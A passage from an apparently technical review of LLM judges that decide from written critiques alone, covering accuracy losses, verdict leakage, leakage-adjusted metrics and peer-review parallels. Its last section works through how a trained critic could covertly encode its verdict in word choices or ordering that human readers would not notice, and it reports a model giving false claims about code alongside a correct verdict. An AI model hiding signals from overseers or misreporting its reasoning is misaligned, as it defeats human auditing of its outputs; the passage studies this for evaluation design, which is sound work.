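| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| Addition of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | −3.6 |

Accuracy falls by a mean of 3.6 points across the five tasks, mostly because of a 13-point loss on MMLU. The average loss on the other four tasks is 1.2 points. The margins of error are about 5 points for each ARC-Challenge and SVAMP score and about 2 or 3 for the rest, so only the losses on GSM8K and MMLU are clearly larger than chance variation.

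MMLU covers more subjects than ARC-Challenge, and some of its questions include long passages that 150 tokens can't restate. These differences plausibly explain the result on MMLU, but the experiments don't test that. The multiple-choice format can't explain the result, because ARC-Challenge has the same format and showed no loss.

Part of the loss may come from the training recipe. Viteri and colleagues tried several variants of training without the question. One reached 62.8% on MMLU, which would cut the loss there to 5.9 points. Another, which left out the direct improvement of the reading step, reached 62.2% on GSM8K, only 1.1 points below the version trained with the question. Comparing the best of several variants trained without the question with a single version trained with it understates the loss, but the spread between recipes is about as large as the losses. Training can also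 fail. One variant fell to 0% on GSM8K and SVAMP, and a different model, Qwen3 4B, rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K with the main recipe but only from 0% to 0.5% on addition.

On a sixth task, hiding the input seems to have helped. The model read a 200-token passage from a Wikipedia article, wrote up to 50 tokens of notes, and predicted the next 100 tokens of the article. The average log-likelihood of the real continuation was −2.56 for the version that saw only its own notes and −2.90 for the version that also saw the passage. Seeing the passage as well could not make an ideal predictor worse, so the difference must come from how the two versions learned.

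The length limits probably lowered the accuracy of both versions. Limited to 100 tokens per GSM8K problem, even the version that could see the question scored only 63.3%, while the Gemma model of similar size in Jia and Mu's experiments scored 87% on the same set in ordinary use. A looser limit would give the restricted model more room to restate the question, so it might lose less accuracy.

The trained model's reasoning helps explain why the losses were often small. Before training, the model responded to an addition problem with general advice about adding step by step. After training, it kept a running total from "1 + 47 = 48" up to 761 and then gave 761 as the answer. Its solution to a problem about two frogs' weights also ended with the answer, 108 pounds. Once the text contains the answer, the second step is mostly copying. Getting a verdict from a critique that ends with "A is better"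 would be just as easy.

### Damaging the text and changing the reader

Viteri and colleagues also tested how much each version depended on its reasoning by damaging that reasoning. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut off the beginning or the end, each at five levels of severity. Averaged over the question-answering tasks, the version without the question lost 8.9 percentage points more accuracy than the version with it. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the Wikipedia task, the extra drop in log-probability grew from 0.24 when the damage affected 20% of the reasoning to 0.98 when it affected all of it.

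The design largely guarantees these differences, since a model without the question has only the text to use. The addition task is more informative. Replacing 20% of the characters made about half of the correct answers wrong in both versions, and over all kinds of damage the version without the question lost 1.5 points less. A model with full access can evidently depend just as heavily on its own text when it can't solve the problem without writing. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that errors in written steps carried through more often on harder tasks. Hiding the input should reduce accuracy only slightly on such problems, because the answer already comes from the text.

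A further test changed which model read the reasoning. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its reasoning also raised the probability of the correct answer for Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. On Wikipedia text, Mistral's reasoning did the same for Llama. Developers of a critique-only judge could therefore probably replace the model that reads the critique with another. But the tests measured the probability of the right answer, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost.

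Judging differs from these tasks in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. A verdict between two responses contains at most one bit of information, far less than the answer to an arithmetic problem, so it takes little text to convey. But the critic has to describe two responses that may each be much longer than a school arithmetic problem, and often no calculation can settle which is better.

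### Verdicts recovered from judges' critiques

PRIMEAPE allows a rough estimate of the loss for preferences. The judges' own verdicts, given without written reasons, agreed with the human annotators 26–69% of the time, compared with 42–58% for the verdicts that the language-inference model drew from critiques. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, agreement was 69% for its own verdicts and 58% for the inferred ones. For Phi-4-mini, the weakest, it was 26% and 46%, so its critiques seem better than its own verdicts.

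Comparing the inferred figures with the judges' own figures is misleading as it stands. In the inferred figures, A, B and tie are weighted equally, whereas in the judges' own figures, every comparison within a language and criterion is weighted equally. Under the second method, a judge gains a lot by predicting ties, which make up 95% of the human labels for safety. Unreadable verdicts are also counted as errors in the judges' own figures. More than a third of Phi-4-mini's verdicts were unreadable, but the inference model could still draw a verdict from its critiques.

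The test with human readers gives a fairer basis. When a judge's verdict was right, people recovered it from 84.7% of the critiques, and when the verdict was wrong, they arrived at the right one from 2.1%. Take a judge that is right in 60 of 100 comparisons. People who read only its critiques would get

0.847 × 60 + 0.021 × 40 ≈ 52

right, a loss of about 8 points. On the same critiques, the inference model's rates were 79.1% and 14.4%, which gives about 53 right. People also answered "can't tell" for 7.7% of the critiques. If they had guessed between A, B and tie, they would have gained two or three correct verdicts, which brings the loss down to 5 or 6 points. This is arithmetic on pooled rates from three languages, so it only indicates the likely size of the loss.

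The judges in PRIMEAPE had no training in writing for a separate reader, and the prompt asked for only one or two sentences. A critic with such training would probably lose less accuracy. Longer text alone doesn't seem to be enough. When the judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, their critiques were twice as long as when they assessed the criteria together (65 tokens against 33), but the inferred verdicts agreed with the annotators slightly less often (49.6% against 52.0%).

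Mikhailov and colleagues also deleted every sentence that contained a term expressing preference or equality, such as "better" or "tie". Agreement between the inferred verdicts and the annotators fell from 49.8% to 46.8%. The three-point drop is only a rough measure of how much accuracy depends on openly stated preferences, because the deletion also removed some real reasons, such as "better sentence structure", and the comparison excludes the 6.5% of critiques that had almost no text left.

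### Review text against review scores

Peer review offers a human parallel, because reviewers both write an assessment of a paper and score it. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) compared how well the scores and the text predict acceptance, using about 30,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2025. A small neural network trained on the reviewers' scores was right 91% of the time. The best result from text alone was 81%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with only the sections on weaknesses. The conference accepted about 32% of papers, so predicting rejection every time would be right about 68% of the time. The text improved on that baseline by 13 points and the scores by 23.

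The ten-point gap is between a network trained on thousands of past decisions and a language model without that training. The gap is smaller when the same untrained language model makes both predictions.

| Model | Accuracy from scores | Best accuracy from text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 78% |

The average difference is 3 points, although each figure for text is the best of three selections from the reviews. All the language models' accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that Wen tested them on a small sample, perhaps 100 papers. If so, differences of two or three points mean little.

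Wen's results also include a case where extra information made a real model worse. Accepting every paper with an average score above 5.8 was right 90.7% of the time, while a neural network trained on both the scores and the text was right at most 86.8% of the time. An ideal predictor would have ignored the text wherever it didn't help.

Wen attributes the weakness of the text to politeness. Reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive words than negative ones, so criticism was hard to distinguish from courtesy. Counting such words is crude, because a review can praise ten things and still identify an error that justifies rejection. The explanation is plausible for human reviewers, who know that the authors will read their comments. Politeness should matter less for an AI critic, which a developer can instruct to be blunt. Training through the reader should also discourage politeness,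 because it penalises vague critiques.

Peer review differs from AI judging in other ways that make its ten-point gap a poor predictor of how much accuracy a judge would lose. The people who decide on acceptance see the reviewers' scores, so the scores predict the decision partly because they influence it. Acceptance also depends on how a paper compares with thousands of others that its reviews don't discuss, whereas a preference critique can discuss both candidates.

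The difficulty of recognizing a decisive objection probably does carry over. The models wrongly expected acceptance for some rejected papers whose average score was 5.6, close to the threshold. These papers tended to have one or two scores far below the rest, which suggests that a single strong objection led to the rejection. A fatal objection is harder to spot in a list of weaknesses than a 3 among several 6s, because it can look like any other item. The reader of a critique has the same problem when the critic lists four faults without indicating which one decides the comparison.

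### Information that verdicts leave out

Full-access judges also lose information between reading the responses and naming a winner. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair looks better on the surface. With verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Without changing the judges, the researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a judge's internal activations. The probe was right 84.6% of the time.

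Much of that gain comes from answer length. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this set, and a probe can learn that rule from the activations. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe reached 68.6% accuracy, against 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On pairs balanced for length, a probe reached 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. The judges' activations therefore contain some information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

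The probe's advantage over the judges' verdicts depends on the benchmark. Across eight sets of pairs, the probe was right 72.1% of the time and verdicts averaged over both answer orders were right 62.5% of the time, but most of the difference comes from two sets in which length predicts the label unusually well. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label, both were right about 55% of the time. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, probes had no clear advantage over the judges' own scores.

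These results bear on critiques only indirectly, because the study compared probes with verdicts, not with written critiques. If a probe can extract a signal from a judge's activations, a critic might be able to put the same signal into words, and a critique-only judge could be more accurate than a full-access verdict. But the probe learned from human labels which signals to use. When the researchers applied a probe fitted on other judges to a new judge without any labels from it, accuracy rose by 8 points on LLMBar and fell by 1 and 3 points on two other sets. They also stress that a signal can be present in the activations without affecting the judge's decision.

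Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether removing biases improves judgment. They found a direction in each judge's activations that represents length, and removed it. The bias towards long answers disappeared, but agreement with human labels didn't improve. Correcting for position on LLMBar lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly masked length bias. Hiding the responses from a reader may have a similar effect. The reader can't be swayed by their length, but it still needs a critique that identifies the real difference between them.

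### Which pairs should lose most

None of these studies measures the loss for different kinds of preference pair, so the following is inference. A pair adds to the loss only when a full-access judge would get it right and the critique doesn't convey the reason.

Judges that see only the critique should lose accuracy on close calls, which depend on how large each response's advantages are, because critics tend to describe size coarsely. A critic might write that A is slightly clearer and B slightly more complete. A judge that sees both responses can compare those advantages, while one that sees only the critique has to guess which is larger. But judges that see the responses also do badly on close calls, which limits how much accuracy can be lost. In Wen's study, when scores conflicted near the threshold, even they predicted acceptance only about half the time. The largest losses should come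 from close pairs on which annotators still agree.

Style is hard to put into words. Consistent with this, Spangher and colleagues estimated that less of the preference could be expressed in humour and creative writing than in code or law. A critic can report that a joke falls flat, but the reader can't judge the joke for itself. Here too, judges that see the full responses are less accurate to begin with, so there is less accuracy to lose. In PRIMEAPE, the best judge's F1 score was 40 for naturalness and 59 for relevance. Quoting a short passage from each response would help, but the more a critic quotes, the more of the responses the reader sees.

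Long responses force the critic to leave more out, but this need not make the verdict less accurate. FRESH, the system that classifies texts from short extracts, lost the most accuracy on single sentences and almost none on long film reviews, probably because a long review expresses its opinion many times. Similarly, a critique can report in one sentence that a response rambles throughout. Accuracy is more likely to suffer when the verdict depends on a detail that occurs once, such as a wrong date in the twelfth paragraph, or on a contradiction between distant passages.

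Deriving the verdict from the critique alone could even improve accuracy on pairs like those in LLMBar, where polish and length mislead judges that see the responses. A reader given only the critique sees neither, but accuracy would improve only if the critic, which does see the polish, still reported the real fault.

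## Critiques that give away the verdict without giving a reason

Verdict leakage is any way in which a critique reveals the verdict without giving a reason for it. Covert forms are ones that a person reading the critique wouldn't recognise. Open forms are in plain view. Suppose a critic writes this about the two advertisements for Tips:

"Response B is lively, polished copy, though it leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Response A is clumsy. It omits the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the 100-character limit, which matters more than anything B leaves out. A client would run B and send A back. B is better."

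The reasons are the four specific faults and the remark about how much the limit matters. With those deleted, any reader would still choose B from what remains: "Response B is lively, polished copy. Response A is clumsy. A client would run B and send A back. B is better."

| Form of leakage | In the example | Could a reader reach the verdict with every reason deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the winner | "B is better." | Yes, with certainty |
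| Restating the verdict in other words | "A client would run B and send A back." | Yes, almost as surely |
| Unequal praise | "lively, polished" against "clumsy" | Usually |
| Unequal length or order | B comes first, and A gets more text | Only if the reader knows the critic's habits |

A search for words like "better" finds the last sentence of the critique but misses the one about the client. Unequal praise is harder to classify, because "clumsy" is an opinion about A's writing and may well be correct. The word counts as leakage here because it doesn't point to anything in A that anyone could check.

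Length and order reveal very little in a single critique. In the example, the critique legitimately spends more text on A because A has more faults. But if a critic discusses the winner first in 95 of 100 critiques, a reader trained on those critiques can predict the critic's choice from order alone with 95% accuracy. A general-purpose reader that has never seen this critic's work has no information about this habit.

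### Why a successful reader proves little

A critique that reads only "A is better" is enough to determine the verdict, and a system built on such critiques can be more accurate than one whose critic gives reasons.

Suppose a critic prefers the right response in 80 of 100 pairs. If it writes only the name of the winner, the reader follows it every time and the system is right 80% of the time. If it writes only reasons, and the reader draws the critic's conclusion from them 90% of the time, the system gets 72 of those 80 pairs right, plus 2 of the other 20, where the reader misreads a mistaken critique. Its accuracy is then 74%, 6 points lower than that of the system that gives no reasons, so accuracy alone can't show whether the critiques contain reasons. Camburu and colleagues' model predicted labels from human explanations with high accuracy, but those explanations may also have given away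 the labels without giving reasons.

To tell the two systems apart, a developer has to measure what a critique contributes apart from the verdict. Researchers who study explanations of classifiers have worked on this problem since 2020, though in their work the classifier's label takes the place of the verdict.

### Sorting explanations by whether they reveal the label

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps an observer predict the model's output. The simplest measure is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus the observer's accuracy with the input alone. An explanation that merely states the output scores very well on this measure. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction, LAS, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

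Their observer is a language model that also tries to predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. Let s(x, e) be 1 if the observer is right when it sees input x and explanation e, and 0 if it is wrong, and let s(x) be the same for the input alone. For a group G of explanations,

gain(G) = average over G of [ s(x, e) − s(x) ]

LAS = ½ × [ gain(leaking group) + gain(non-leaking group) ]

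Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 10 raise it from 70% to 75%. The simple measure gives an average gain of 23 points. LAS gives (25 + 5) / 2, or 15 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

LAS works badly for critique-only judges. Under its definition, a critique leaks if an observer can predict the verdict from the critique alone, so a plain list of A's three faults leaks just as "B is better" does. A critique-only judge needs critiques from which the reader can always recover the verdict. If it succeeded completely, every critique would leak, the non-leaking group would be empty, and LAS would be undefined. Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations with a penalty for leakage, which could raise the LAS score. In a critique-only judge, the same penalty would discourage the critiques that the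 design requires.

### Training an observer to ignore the leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to discount the words that leak the label and score whatever is left. They first train a small, simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone. They then calculate how much each word contributes to the model's predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag the words above a threshold. They choose a weak model because it is unlikely to learn any reasoning and will rely on shortcuts, such as the word "True" in "The answer is True."

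Another model then refills the flagged positions once for each possible label. One version of the explanation may now read "The answer is True" and another "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same. The rest of the text mostly stays intact, since the model changes only words that depend on the label.

Finally, an evaluator learns to predict the label from the question and the explanation, using all the versions. Its training includes a penalty that grows if adjusting the evaluator to suit one version would improve its predictions there. This pushes the evaluator towards features that work equally well in every version, and the stated answer isn't one of them. The score is

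average of [ log p(label | question, explanation) − log p′(label | question) ]

where p′ comes from a model trained without explanations.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method by deliberately leaking answers into explanations. For yes-or-no questions that require several facts, they started from explanations that listed the facts. For example, the list explaining why Chuck Norris could ride a horse stated that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. They then added the answer to the list, replaced the list with the answer, or replaced it with a sentence that merely combined the question and answer. Each row uses a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

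| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Question and answer combined | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with a larger evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Same score without the leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

The third row quantifies the problem with "A is better". If the question leaves a model undecided between two labels, an explanation can add at most log 2, or 0.693. The bare answer scored 0.673, nearly the maximum, and adding three true and relevant facts didn't raise the score. With the leakage steps, the facts alone scored about three times as high as the bare answer, or sixteen times with the larger evaluator, and adding the answer to them made little difference.

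The results were similar for multiple-choice questions. RORA scored the human explanations at 1.30, the same explanations with the answer added at 1.33, and the answer alone at 0.025. LAS ranked the answer alone highest.

Jiang and colleagues also had people rate how much new information each explanation contained. RORA's scores for individual explanations correlated with these ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier measure that subtracts what a restatement of the question and answer would contribute. This is an improvement, but the correlation is still weak, so RORA is better suited to comparing two critics over many critiques than to grading a single critique. The penalty also needs tuning. When Jiang and colleagues set it very high, the evaluator ignored useful content too, and the scores of both good and bad explanations fell towards zero.

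RORA doesn't test whether an explanation is true. The invented year in the Eiffel Tower example is specific, relevant and different from the verdict, so it would probably score high whenever A was the right choice.

The step that flags words would also have trouble with preference critiques. "True" reveals a label by itself, but the names A and B appear in almost every critique, and only their arrangement reveals the winner. A model that adds up the contributions of single words can't distinguish "A is better than B" from "B is better than A". A developer would need a model that accounts for word order but is still too weak to follow the reasons. No result in *RORA* shows how well that would work for critiques.

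### A test that gives the bare label top marks

*FRAME* sets out three requirements for measures of this kind. First, an explanation that consists only of the model's predicted label should get the highest score. Second, rewording that label should leave the score about the same, while changing its meaning should lower it. Third, the bare label's score should stay steady whether or not the model is accurate.

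None of the existing measures met all three requirements on the three datasets tested, two of commonsense questions and one of sentence pairs. The study attributes this to the observers, which were language models already trained on large collections of text. That training helped them predict some labels, so the scores partly reflected the observers' prior knowledge instead of what the explanations contributed. A replacement measure that used observers without this earlier training did over 40% better on average on the first and third requirements.

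RORA would fail the first requirement by design, since it gives the bare label a score near zero. The two studies conflict because they test different things. The requirements in *FRAME* concern whether an explanation is consistent with the label, and the label is perfectly consistent with itself. Jiang and colleagues test whether the explanation adds anything to the label.

Both tests are useful for a critique-only judge, but they check different components. The requirements in *FRAME* are suited to testing the reader. A developer can give the reader "A is better", "A is the stronger response" and "B is better" and check that it returns A, A and B. A reader that gets these wrong will also misread subtler critiques. Planted leaks are suited to testing the measure a developer uses to grade critiques. If adding "A is better" to a critique raises its grade, the grade partly measures leakage.

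### Asking the observer about a different question

An alternative is to show the observer the answer from the start and have it predict something else. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw the passage, a question and the model's answer to it. It then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage, once with an explanation of the original answer and once without. Because the observer already had the original answer, an explanation that only restated it added no information.

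Hong and Roth ran 1,204 such pairs of questions. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of answers the observer predicted exactly, in percentage points.

| Explanation of the original answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
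| Short justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The single word or short phrase that most influenced it | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For one passage, the observer had to predict how the model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicted a date. When it saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, which noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. In another case, the reasoning misled the observer into expecting no answer when the model gave a name.

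The justifications written after the answer helped very little, and judges are usually prompted for something similar, a short explanation with a choice. But Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification and for full step-by-step reasoning, so the gap between the two may come from the amount of detail as much as from the order of writing. Using another model to turn the most influential parts of the passage into a fluent sentence improved results by only about 2 points.

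Most of the benefit also came from information about the passage, not about the particular model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's answers and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other models' answers. A large gain therefore shows that an explanation has content beyond the answer, but not that this content produced the answer.

No one appears to have used this test on preference judges, though it would be simple to adapt. The observer would see the two advertisements, the critique and the verdict for B, then predict the judge's verdict after A had been shortened to fit the 100-character limit. A critique that consists only of "B is better" would not help with this prediction. If the critique lists exceeding the limit as A's main problem, the observer has reason to think the judge might now choose A. The observer needs to see the responses, but only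 during the test, so the judge can still base its verdict on the critique alone.

### When a grader can't avoid seeing the verdict

Open leakage is a problem even for people who only want to grade explanations. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, assess programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. Half the programs contained planted defects, such as a reversed sign, that made the physics wrong without stopping the program from running. After reading and running the code, each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the simulation was valid, a score from 0 to 10, and an explanation.

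Berman and colleagues then took the 488 cases in which a model had correctly called a program invalid and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the explanations. Ideally, the grader wouldn't have known the score, but 89% of the explanations stated it in prose. Removing the separate score field would rarely have hidden it, so the researchers told the grader to disregard the score.

The 89% figure shows how easily a prompt can bring the verdict into the explanation, but it is not an estimate of how often preference critiques name a winner. The models assessed one program at a time, and their instructions asked them to justify both the verdict and the score, which encouraged them to mention the score. A judge prompt in the EnGRICH study asks for "a brief summary of your reasoning for the choice", which similarly encourages the judge to state its verdict.

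The grading shows why hiding the score would have been worthwhile. With thinking enabled, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every planted defect in 31% of its correct verdicts and made a false claim about the code in 21%. In one case without thinking, a reversed sign in a fluid simulation soon made the values meaningless. The model reported the meaningless values but attributed them to a shock-wave speed calculation that was identical in the valid program. A reader given that explanation would still correctly answer "invalid", so a developer who only counted correct answers would miss the mistake. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time.

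A human expert graded 20 of the explanations and agreed with the grader about false claims in 18. But the expert also saw the scores in them, so this check can't show whether knowing the score influenced the grades.

### Deleting the verdict

The obvious fix for open leakage is to delete verdict statements before anyone reads or grades the critique. Li and colleagues do this carefully when they evaluate EnGRICH, their training method in which a helper lists the points a critique should cover. They use the deletion to measure critique quality, and it plays no part in producing verdicts.

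GPT-5.5 first splits each critique into separate claims and backs each one with an exact quotation. Its instructions are to "exclude only standalone verdicts", formatting and introductions that contain no evaluation. It has to keep vague praise, unsupported assertions and repeated points, and it may not work out a reason from the verdict. A critique that contains only a verdict yields no claims. The same model then scores how well these claims match the points in a human critique of the same pair, and the claims and points are paired one to one, as in the Qwen team's benchmark. Agreeing with the human about which response is better doesn't count as a match. If the matches add up to M, the critique has a claims and the human critique has h points, the score is

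2M / (a + h)

If the extraction drops the last two sentences of the critique of the Tips advertisements, seven claims remain: the four faults, the remark about the limit, and the praise and blame in "lively, polished" and "clumsy". If only the four faults match the expert's four points, the score is 8 / (7 + 4), or 0.73. Without the vague praise and blame, it would be 8 / (5 + 4), or 0.89. "B is better" alone scores 0. Keeping the vague claims makes sense in a measure of quality because they lower the critique's score.

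Li and colleagues average this score only over pairs on which all the compared judges chose correctly, so a judge can't benefit from better verdicts. Rewarding critiques for covering the listed points raised the score from 14.5 to 18.2 out of 100 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and from 15.0 to 19.4 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge. The full method also made verdicts more accurate than outcome-only training did. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 69.2% against 65.9% for Qwen, and 70.3% against 67.4% for Gemma. A chatbot trained with the Gemma judge as its reward followed checkable instructions 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one trained with the outcome-only judge and 84.8% before this training.

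Scores below 20 mean that, with the verdict excluded, even the better critiques shared few specific points with the human ones. But the measure penalises a judge for every true point that the human annotator didn't mention.

During training, the deletion is much cruder. The helper receives the critique without the final-choice field, but sentences such as "B is better" remain in the text. This does little harm to the grading, because the helper only checks whether the critique covers specific points, and naming the winner isn't one of them.

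Another part of the training leaks more information about the right answer. When all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair choose the wrong response, the judge revises one of them after seeing the helper's comments. Li and colleagues withhold the right answer so that the judge can't simply switch its choice. But the judge is asked to revise only after choosing wrongly, and there are only two responses, so switching is always correct. The old critique shows which response it favoured. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't prove that the evidence improved.

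### What deletion leaves and what it destroys

In a critique-only judge, the reader would see the critique after deletion. Deleting the last two sentences of the Tips critique leaves "lively, polished" and "clumsy", and a reader could still guess the winner from those words. A stricter filter could remove them too, but it would need a threshold for how specific a remark must be to count as a reason. "Clumsy" is vague, "clumsy rhythm" is less vague, and "the second sentence has three clauses that start the same way" is a reason.

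The critic's choice of points can also reveal the verdict, even after filtering. If a critic writes only "A omits the product's name. A uses hashtags," both points are true and neither states a verdict, but any reader would choose B. No filter can fix this, because what the critic left out gives the verdict away.

In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models could use the blanks left by masked words as clues. In English, "not" follows an auxiliary verb, so a blank before a main verb in an unexpected tense probably hides a negation. The blank in "A is ___ than B" reveals less, but if a critic tends to name the winner first in such sentences, the order of the names is enough to reveal the verdict. Removing whole sentences avoids most of these clues. Jiang and colleagues also show with a small theoretical example that mixing masked and unmasked explanations in training doesn't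 solve the problem, because the model can learn to use the stated label where it is present and the reasons where it isn't.

Deletion can also remove the most useful part of a critique. The clause about the limit, "which matters more than anything B leaves out", clearly points to B as the winner. But it is the only place where the critic weighs the faults against each other, and without it the reader has to guess whether a missing selling point outweighs a few extra characters. On close pairs, such a comparison may be the entire reason for the verdict. Filters that look for comparative words are especially likely to remove such comparisons, much as PRIMEAPE's filter removed remarks about better sentence structure.

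A critic can also abuse comparisons of faults by calling whichever fault suits its choice decisive. A reasonable rule would be to keep a comparison if it names the faults on both sides and uses the request to explain why some matter more. The rule would keep "The client set a limit of 100 characters, so A can't run as written, while B only lacks one selling point", which anyone with the request can check. It would reject "A's problems outweigh B's", which fits any pair in which B wins.

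Swapping the verdict gives a developer more information than deleting it. The developer can change "B is better" to "A is better", reverse the sentence about the client, leave the faults as they are and run the reader again. If the reader now chooses A, the stated verdict overrode the reasons. The reasons might still be strong enough to support a verdict by themselves, so the developer also needs a run with both sentences removed. If the reader chooses B in both runs, the faults, the comparison and the tone were enough. To find out how much the tone contributed, the developer can also swap "lively, polished" and "clumsy".

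## Whether training teaches critiques to hide the verdict

If a developer filters sentences like "B is better" out of critiques, the reader may still recover the verdict. The critic may have started to give better reasons. It may also have learned covert encoding, signalling its choice in a way that a person wouldn't notice. Training the critic through the reader rewards both equally, because the reward depends only on whether the reader reaches the right verdict.

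### One bit in several hundred words

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so a critic can hide its verdict in a single choice between interchangeable words, using one when it prefers A and the other when it prefers B. A 200-word critique offers dozens of such choices, and the critic can also arrange its points in any order. A length limit therefore can't prevent this. A very tight limit could even encourage it, because signalling the verdict takes fewer words than explaining it.

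The signal can also be too faint to notice in any one place. Suppose 25 independent word choices each match the critic's preference 60% of the time. A reader that went with the majority would recover the preference about 85% of the time, or about 98% of the time with 101 such choices.

The KL penalty, which charges the critic for departing from its original writing habits, doesn't rule this out either. Suppose the original critic used two interchangeable words equally often, and the trained critic uses the first only when A wins and the second only when B wins. The KL term rises by log 2, or 0.69. If the reader understands the signal and would otherwise be undecided, the reward also rises by 0.69. The signal therefore pays whenever β, the price of a unit of KL, is below 1. Real settings can be far lower. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, a study of judges that supply their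 own training reward, used 0.005 for the largest of their three models and no penalty for the others. (Spreading the signal over 101 faint choices would raise the KL term by about 2.0, so the penalty at least favours a single strong cue, which is easier to find.)

These calculations show that a critic has room to include a signal in its critique and could benefit from doing so. Whether training would produce such a signal depends on what information the critic has when it starts writing and on what the reader can learn.

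### Deciding before writing

Viteri and colleagues, who trained a model to answer questions from its reasoning alone, argue that a model can't store an answer in its text before it has worked the answer out, and that on a hard problem it has to do the working in the text. This argument suits their addition task well, because before training the model could do almost none of the sums and so had no answer to hide when it began writing. Once it had written out the running total, hiding the answer in a code would have added nothing.

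The defence is weaker when a critic can identify the better response before it writes. If response B is in the wrong language, for example, the critic can pick the winner immediately and signal it in the first sentence. When Jia and Mu altered steps, the answers to easy problems rarely changed, and Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to find information about quality in judges' activations that the verdicts didn't reflect. But when Villuri and colleagues forced an early choice on pairs where judges didn't open with a letter, the choice mostly depended on the responses' positions. On such pairs, a critic probably has no settled verdict to encode when it starts writing.

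The defence is even weaker for reasoning models. They deliberate at length before writing the critique, so they may already have decided even a hard comparison when they start writing it. If the developer passes only the finished critique to the reader, the text no longer contains the working that Viteri and colleagues rely on. Passing on the deliberation too would restore that working, but auditors would have much more to read.

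An older experiment shows what can happen when the first component certainly knows the answer in advance. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) studied text classifiers of the kind Lei and colleagues built, in which a selector picks words and a second network predicts the label from them. The paper points out that the selector can pass the label to the second network through an uninformative signal. For example, it might pick only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. These short selections would predict the label perfectly without explaining it.

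Yu and colleagues then built a selector that first classified the whole text and then used the resulting label as an extra input. On beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier given the full text. But the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. In a review that described a beer as cloudy, "pretty gross" and like swamp water, the selector chose a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

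The remedy was a third network that tried to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector received more reward when this network failed, so leaving out real evidence reduced its reward. The match with human annotations recovered to 85.7%, and accuracy fell by about a point. On a harder set of shorter reviews, a classifier that read only the words omitted by the label-first selector was right 85.8% of the time, nearly as often as one that read the selected words (87.0%). Adding the third network reduced the classifier's accuracy on the omitted words to 73.6%.

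A critique has no leftovers in this sense, because the critic writes new sentences. The nearest equivalent would be to have another model list the faults that the critique omits, then test how well a reader could predict the verdict from that list. If that reader predicted the verdict as well as the critique's intended reader did, the critique would have left out much of the evidence.

### What makes hiding worthwhile

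Critics may not learn to encode the verdict covertly, because they usually have an easier option. If a critic is allowed to write "B is better", a competent reader will almost always follow it. If the reader then gives the right verdict a probability of 0.99, the reward is −0.01. The maximum is zero, so a hidden signal could add at most 0.01. The KL penalty also hardly discourages the sentence, since an untrained critic would often write it. Training would therefore probably produce critiques that leak the verdict by openly naming the winner, which any reader can see.

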